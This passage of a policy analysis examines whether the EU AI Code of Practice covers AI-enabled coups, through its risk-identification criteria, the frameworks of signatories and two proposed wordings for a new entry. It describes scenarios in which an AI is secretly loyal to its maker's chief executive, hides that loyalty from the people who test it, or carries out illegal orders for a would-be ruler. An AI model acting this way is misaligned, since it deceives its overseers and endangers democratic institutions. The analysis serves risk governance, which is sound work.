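Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open formulation but conclude that the level of risk is what counts under the current text. Suppose a plot has a 10% chance of success without AI. If older models raise this to 11% and the newest models raise it to 20%, the risk is specific to the newest models and qualifies. If both raise it to 20%, the risk doesn't qualify, although the danger is just as great. The risk of a coup by someone with exclusive access to a far superior model would therefore qualify easily. The risk from using AI to sort through files on protesters might not, because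 older models may do this well enough.

**The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market.** A sudden coup in a large member state should qualify on any reading, because it would disrupt trade, investment and the courts that enforce contracts. Slow backsliding is a harder case, because markets may stay calm while a government weakens its courts. Hacker and colleagues argue against counting only economic interests, since they regard fundamental rights as part of the legal order on which the market rests. On that view, backsliding could qualify too. Even so, a coup in a small country outside the EU might not qualify, whichever company's model the plotters used.

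**The risk's impact must be able to spread at scale across the value chain.** A secret loyalty fits this condition well if thousands of businesses build products on the disloyal model. A single obedient system in a president's office doesn't spread to other businesses, and a model that a company keeps in-house may have no business customers. A company could therefore exclude some of the most alarming scenarios on this ground. But that would be hard to reconcile with the Code's list of four systemic risks. The list includes biological attacks, which one group with access to one model could carry out.

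Appendix 1.2 also lists six characteristics that support a finding of systemic risk but are not essential to it. A coup has most of them. It can happen quickly, be hard to reverse, set off other crises and need only a few people, and its danger grows with the model's capabilities. The remaining characteristic, that the risk depends on how widely people use the model, fits a coup least well.

Manipulation doesn't have to meet these criteria, because it is a listed risk. If a company finds a plausible reason why concentration of power fails any one of them, it has no further duty to analyse that risk.

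The company must describe its open search in the Model Report, so the AI Office can see whether concentration of power came up and, if the company rejected it, ask why. The company must also take into account relevant information from the AI Office and its scientific panel, so it would have to consider a paper on AI-enabled coups if the Office sent one.

### The sources of risk in Appendix 1.3

When a company analyses a candidate risk, it considers the Code's lists of possible sources of systemic risk, including a model's capabilities, its tendencies and how people can use it. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker calls these lists "pretty state-of-the-art". Several entries describe what a coup plotter would need.

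| What the plotter needs | Matching source in Appendix 1.3 |
|---|---|
| A plan | Long-horizon planning, forecasting or strategising |
| Armed force | Control of physical systems |
| Loyal future models | Automation of AI research and development |
| Machines that carry out illegal orders | Lawlessness |
| Exclusive access | Release and distribution strategies |

A company that took concentration of power seriously would therefore have plenty to test, including the planning ability that Google's conversation experiments miss.

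But companies can connect these sources to whichever risk they like. A company might measure a model's ability to plan only to find out whether the model could escape human control, without considering what a president could do with it.

None of the entries on the list describes obedience to one person. Several, such as misalignment, resistance to goal modification and collusion with other AI systems, concern models that don't do what people want. Lawlessness comes closest. Its definition covers more than illegal orders, since it includes acting without reasonable regard to "the legally protected interests of affected persons". That might cover a robot guard that follows a packed court's ruling and drags deputies out of parliament, because the deputies may still have rights under European human-rights law.

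### Has any signatory identified this risk?

No signatory appears to have publicly identified concentration of power as a systemic risk through the open search.

The Future of Life Institute compared the safety frameworks of five developers as they stood in late 2025. Four of the developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) had signed the Safety and Security chapter. The risks in those four frameworks included biological and chemical weapons, hacking, autonomous AI research, manipulation and loss of control, but not concentration of power. OpenAI looked for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a coup with little bloodshed might not have counted. Google didn't describe a formal method for choosing its risk areas.

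Newer documents add little. Google's framework of April 2026 has no capability level for concentration of power, and Blockport's account of OpenAI's newer framework mentions only the four listed risks. Anthropic comes closest in its July 2026 policy, where it warns that automated research could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". But that phrase could describe one country overtaking another as well as one person seizing a state. For now, the company's tests under this heading concern only AI research. Anthropic also says it deals with some legal duties in separate documents.

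METR's template supports the same conclusion, although METR isn't a signatory and wrote it for an imaginary company. The August 2025 version gives concentration of power as an example of a risk to review. The same passage in the November version keeps the five broad types of risk but drops the examples. METR may have been shortening the text, but a company that copied the November version would have one fewer reminder to consider concentration of power.

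Observers disagree about how much the open search will achieve. In its review *GPAI Code of Practice*, ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting, welcomes the removal of an earlier split between "selected" and "other" risks. It believes that companies will no longer treat fundamental rights as secondary. Hacker and colleagues are less confident that companies will consider unlisted risks, because the Code focuses so clearly on the four it lists. So far, the public frameworks fit their view better.

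The evidence is limited, however. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories plus xAI, and the frameworks above come from only a few of them. Companies send their full Model Reports to the AI Office and must publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. So a company may have considered concentration of power and either rejected it or identified it as a systemic risk without the public knowing.

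## Should the category be read more widely, or should seizure of power be named separately?

If companies rarely look for concentration of power on their own, the EU has two ways to make them assess it. The AI Office could read harmful manipulation widely enough to include coups, or the Code could list seizure of power as a fifth risk. The EU could also decide that the present list is good enough.

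Forethought published its study three months before the final Code, so the study does not address how to read the final text. The European Partnership for Democracy wants a new category, but for elections rather than seizure of power. Most of the other arguments are not specific to any organisation.

### The case for a wide reading

A wide reading needs no redrafting, and it has some support in the Code's recitals, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full. Signatories recognise that they must interpret every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks, and that reading the text by its purpose is particularly important because AI develops quickly. They should also take current trends in AI research and adoption into account when they identify risks, under another recital on the precautionary principle. This is a reason to consider coups before AI can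 carry one out.

The argument for a wider reading is that a coup would be among the worst harms AI could cause to a European democracy, and manipulation is the only listed risk whose text mentions democratic processes. A company would defeat the purpose of the risk assessment if it assessed only how plotters might use AI to deceive people, and not how they might use robots. It should therefore treat the entry as covering the destruction of democracy by any means.

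EU lawyers have standard ways of testing such an argument. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies them to the Code's rules on company governance. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, then the purpose. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle of preferring a reading that gives a rule practical effect.

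The ordinary meaning of the entry doesn't support the wide reading for force or for honest planning advice, because neither is among the means it lists. The recital doesn't support it either, because its rule for Appendix 1, which contains the list, is more cautious and tells signatories to consider the probability and severity of harm "in instances of doubt". That rule could help settle whether a battalion commander is a high-stakes decision-maker, which is open to real doubt. It doesn't extend the list to surrounding a parliament with drones, because there is hardly any doubt that this isn't persuasion.

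The Code's purpose is a stronger argument for the wide reading, since a Code about large-scale harm should plainly lead companies to consider coups. But that doesn't mean they must do so under the heading of manipulation, because the open search exists for serious risks that aren't on the list. The open search may not be working, as a defender of the wide reading could reply, but a company that neglects it could ignore a strained reading of manipulation just as easily. The company would also have a better excuse, because it signed a text with a particular list and could fairly complain that the AI Office had added to the list without asking.

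### What the separate mention of concentration of power implies

The surrounding text also counts against the wide reading. Appendix 1.1 lists concentration of power among its examples for the open search, but the manipulation entry in Appendix 1.4 doesn't mention it. The drafters named it in one place, so they presumably left it out of the other on purpose (lawyers call this an *a contrario* argument).

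The separate mention of concentration of power doesn't show that a coup by deception falls outside manipulation. Critical infrastructure appears both among the examples for the open search and in the cyber-offence entry, yet nobody would conclude that cyber offence excludes attacks on power stations. Democratic processes also appear in both the examples and the listed risks. The drafters based the listed risks on the broad types in Appendix 1.1, so some overlap is expected. The separate mention shows only that manipulation probably isn't meant to cover concentration of power as a whole, since the drafters would then have had little reason to mention it separately.

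Appendix 1.3 is better evidence of what the drafters meant. It lists the ability "to manipulate, persuade, or deceive" as one source of risk, and strategising and the control of physical systems as others. When the drafters described loss of control, they used several items from that list, including self-replication and power-seeking. For manipulation they used only the item about persuasion and deception, and added targeting. They left out strategising and the control of physical systems, which would have covered planning and armed machines.

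A more modest version of the wide reading is still defensible despite these objections. It would settle cases that the Code's wording leaves open, such as the battalion commander on the night of a coup, or a model that hides its loyalty from the people who test it. Both cases involve deception, so anyone applying a purposive reading only has to decide whether the target or the method is close enough to what the category describes. The AI Office could confirm this reading in guidance, and signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with the Office's guidance on the AI Act. Guidance that extended manipulation to obedient robots would be much easier to challenge.

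### The case for a separate entry

Forethought addresses its recommendations to AI developers and governments in general, and its summary doesn't propose a new entry in the Code. Besides rules against assisting coups, it wants developers to:

- let several independent groups test whether models follow those rules
- search for secret loyalties in the models, their training data and the code used to train them
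- build security that works against senior executives
- share information about their models' capabilities and about how they use their computing power.

The paper recommends that governments require these measures through procurement, regulation and legislation. It also recommends that legislatures build their own technical expertise, and that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

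Listing seizure of power as a separate risk would be one way for the EU to follow the advice about regulation. Every signatory would then have to assess the risk that its models help someone to seize power. But the Code governs developers, so listing the risk couldn't stop a defence ministry from putting all its drones under one commander.

Forethought recognises that a powerful leader could remove safeguards on the way to taking power. It replies that no leader can single-handedly remove certain safeguards, such as government oversight or contract terms that the software enforces. It adds that leaders may consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity. This last claim is hard to test, though it fits Singh's account of why officers join coups.

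The proposal aimed most directly at the Code comes from the European Partnership for Democracy, which wants its category for civic discourse and elections added when the AI Office reviews the text. That category would do little about the military or drones. The organisation also recommends impact assessments and internal rules for public bodies that use general-purpose AI, which could reveal some automated enforcement.

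The best evidence for naming seizure of power separately comes from the safety frameworks that companies write when they choose the risks themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. The frameworks concentrated on predefined categories such as biological weapons and hacking, and most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had identified before. The scores involve judgement and cover written promises, which may differ from what the companies do, but the results suggest that a risk gets much more attention once it has its own category.

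Recent appeals to the EU have mostly concerned enforcement. In November 2026, three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell sent EU leaders an open letter asking for full enforcement of the Code and a way to verify companies' statements about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The same month, the EU's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group recommended that regulation keep pace with new risks and that Europe learn to evaluate AI independently of its makers. The abstract of their statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, doesn't mention coups.

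The Commission sometimes names risks beyond the four listed ones. When it announced the start of enforcement in summer 2026, it named threats to fundamental rights alongside the four as an example of large-scale harm, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. It could draw attention to seizures of power in the same way. That would put some pressure on companies, but it wouldn't give them the duties that come with a listed risk.

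### Reasons to leave the list alone

The most obvious objection is that people disagree about which seizures of power are illegitimate. Law-following AI has the same problem, and it would be odd for an AI company in California to settle such disagreements.

But a company doesn't need to settle such disputes to assess a risk in advance. It can write a scenario that almost everyone would call a seizure of power, such as troops closing a parliament after a lost election. Companies already have to make similar judgements under the Code when they decide what counts as "distortion". The objection is stronger once a model is in use and has to either help a particular official with a particular decree or refuse. But a company can also use safeguards that don't depend on the model's judgement, such as keeping records of a government customer's use or requiring two officials to approve certain commands.

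A more technical objection to adding coups to the Code's list of risks is that there is no accepted threshold or test for them. Listed risks need measurable capability tiers, and loyalty is hard to divide into such tiers. Listing coups would therefore remove the flexibility the Code allows for unlisted risks.

The Code offers a partial answer, since tiers may also take a model's tendencies into account. A tier could combine the ability to run a drone fleet without human operators with the share of illegal orders the model carries out in tests. To test planning, a company could borrow the design of biological-risk trials and have two teams, only one with the model, try to take over a simulated country. It could set a tier at the point where the model doubles a team's success rate. The Code's examples of evaluation methods include simulations and studies of how much a model helps people. If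 tiers still proved unworkable, the drafters could list the risk and let companies use other criteria.

The risks already on the list don't have accepted thresholds either. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and that many of their thresholds relied on words such as "severe" with no stated way to measure them. Google still calls its manipulation level exploratory. The remaining objection is that a company could take a low score in a simulation as proof that its model is harmless, even though volunteers in a simulated country don't risk execution.

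Coups are also crimes already, but that does not make a rule for AI developers unnecessary. Biological attacks and hacking are crimes too, and both are on the list. Criminal law mostly acts after the event, and after a successful coup the plotters control the prosecutors. A leader who changes the law before each step may not commit a crime at all. Whereas criminal law punishes plotters, the Code is meant to make developers think about their models before plotters use them.

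The objection that a developer is a poor judge of its own leaders is harder to answer, because staff would have to assess their own chief executive. Stelling and colleagues found few internal checks on the pressure this would put on staff. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

The Code's safeguard is evaluation by outside testers who can't be financially dependent on the company or under its control. As long as outside researchers follow certain rules, the company can't retaliate against them for publishing what they find after a model's release. It normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission has also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

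These protections have a weakness that would matter especially for coups. A company may go ahead without outside evaluators if it has searched early and failed to find qualified ones, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. Many people know how to test a model's hacking skills, but very few have experience testing whether it would help overthrow a government, so a company might search in good faith and find nobody. It would then have to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but it would still make that decision itself.

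A dishonest chief executive can corrupt an assessment of manipulation or loss of control just as easily as one of coup risk, so none of this is a good reason to omit coups. It does support the independent verification that the open letter asks for. Without that verification, a new entry would work better against presidents and generals who use a company's model than against the people who run the company.

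A fifth entry would also take time and money. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and Hugging Face already feared that four compulsory risks would shut out smaller developers. For the 5 to 15 companies the drafters had in mind, the added cost would be modest compared with the cost of training their models.

### Two trial wordings

How well a new entry worked would depend on its wording. Here are two illustrations, which nobody has proposed:

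- **Broad:** Risks from enabling a person or small group to gain or keep political power illegitimately, including by weakening democratic institutions.
- **Narrow:** Risks from enabling a person or small group to take or keep control of a state by force, or in defiance of an election result or a binding court ruling.

| Case | Broad wording | Narrow wording |
|---|---|---|
| A forged royal broadcast tells troops to join a coup | Covered | Covered, because it helps an armed takeover |
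| A model plans a coup | Covered, whether the plan relies on tanks or on new laws | Covers a plan to storm parliament but misses a plan to end judicial independence through a formally valid law |
| A robot force obeys only the president | Covered, if the company accepts that his use of it would be illegitimate | Covered, but so is a lawful government that uses robots to defeat a coup |
| An AI system is secretly loyal to its maker's chief executive | Covered | Covers drones that attack parliament but misses an adviser that quietly steers ministers for years |
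| A model gives a candidate lawful campaign advice | Wrongly covers some of it | Not covered |

As written, the broad wording leaves out very little, but it could also cover honest campaigning. Suppose a party campaigns honestly to abolish the upper house of parliament and asks a model which districts to visit. Opponents would call this an attack on a democratic institution, and because "including" sets a minimum in the Code, a company could hardly exclude the campaign. Companies might respond by making their models refuse ordinary political work, or they might decide that "illegitimately" means whatever the local courts say. In the second case, the entry would no longer cover a president who has packed the constitutional court.

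The narrow wording avoids most arguments about legitimacy because it refers to force, election results and court rulings. But governments also use force to defend themselves. When the Japanese government sent soldiers against the rebels in 1936, it was keeping control of the state by force. Adding the word "unlawful" would exclude that case but bring back the dispute about who decides what is lawful. An explicit exception for defending an elected government or a functioning court would be clumsier, but easier for a company to apply.

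With such an exception, the narrow wording is better than the broad one for a compulsory list. Its cases are specific enough to turn into scenarios and tests, and it excludes ordinary politics. It doesn't cover a secretly loyal AI adviser that misleads ministers, but the manipulation category already does. A more serious gap is that it excludes a leader who dismantles the courts through valid legislation. The broad wording would include him, but AI companies would then have to judge the constitutional merits of a bill, which they would probably do badly. The risk of such a leader seems better suited to the open search, where a company can consider it without having to define a measurable tier.

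Neither wording covers a takeover by a mass movement. This gap matters less for AI-enabled coups, because a movement with millions of active supporters doesn't need AI as a substitute for people.

### How and when the Code can change

Under Article 56(8) of the AI Act, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the review and adaptation of codes of practice. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Office will review this Code at least every two years. Counting from publication, the first review is due by July 2027. The Office may also facilitate formal updates in response to new technology, changes in the risks or experience with applying the Act, and may propose a faster procedure for them. A clear demonstration that AI could help someone seize power would fit any of these three grounds for an update.

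In their statement, the experts who chaired the drafting recommended a similar schedule, with reviews about every two years. These would include input from independent experts but need not be as thorough as the original nine months of drafting. The chairs also wanted the option of emergency updates that take effect immediately, but only in "very rare and exceptional cases". An attempted AI-enabled coup in a member state would surely qualify, but the update would come too late to help prevent that attempt.

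Who takes part in a review may affect what goes on the list. The European Partnership for Democracy complains that only 11% of participants in the original drafting represented civil society, while nearly half came from industry. It also found the deadlines too short for organisations with few staff. A seizure-of-power entry would need advocates who understand armies and constitutions as well as AI, and they may not hear about a consultation on AI models unless someone invites them.

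Formal revision is also the slowest route. The AI Office can issue guidance on the existing wording at any time, and it already explains it in meetings with signatories. In July 2026, for example, it told them that studying how people use a model can be part of monitoring after release and inform the risk assessment, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*.

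A company can act even sooner by adding seizure of power to its own safety framework at the next reassessment. It must normally reassess the framework every 12 months, or earlier if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. It could use the narrow wording, try out tests and report the results to the AI Office, which would give the 2027 review better evidence than simulations on paper.

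A new entry would still need the signatories' agreement. According to the European Commission, the AI Office will send them any revised text and invite them to sign it, and a signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed the original Code before companies could rely on it, and they would presumably have to approve a revised version too.

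A company that disliked the new entry could therefore refuse to sign, but it would still have to meet its duties under the AI Act. The Commission expects companies outside the Code to explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. A company that made this comparison would have to explain what it does about seizures of power.
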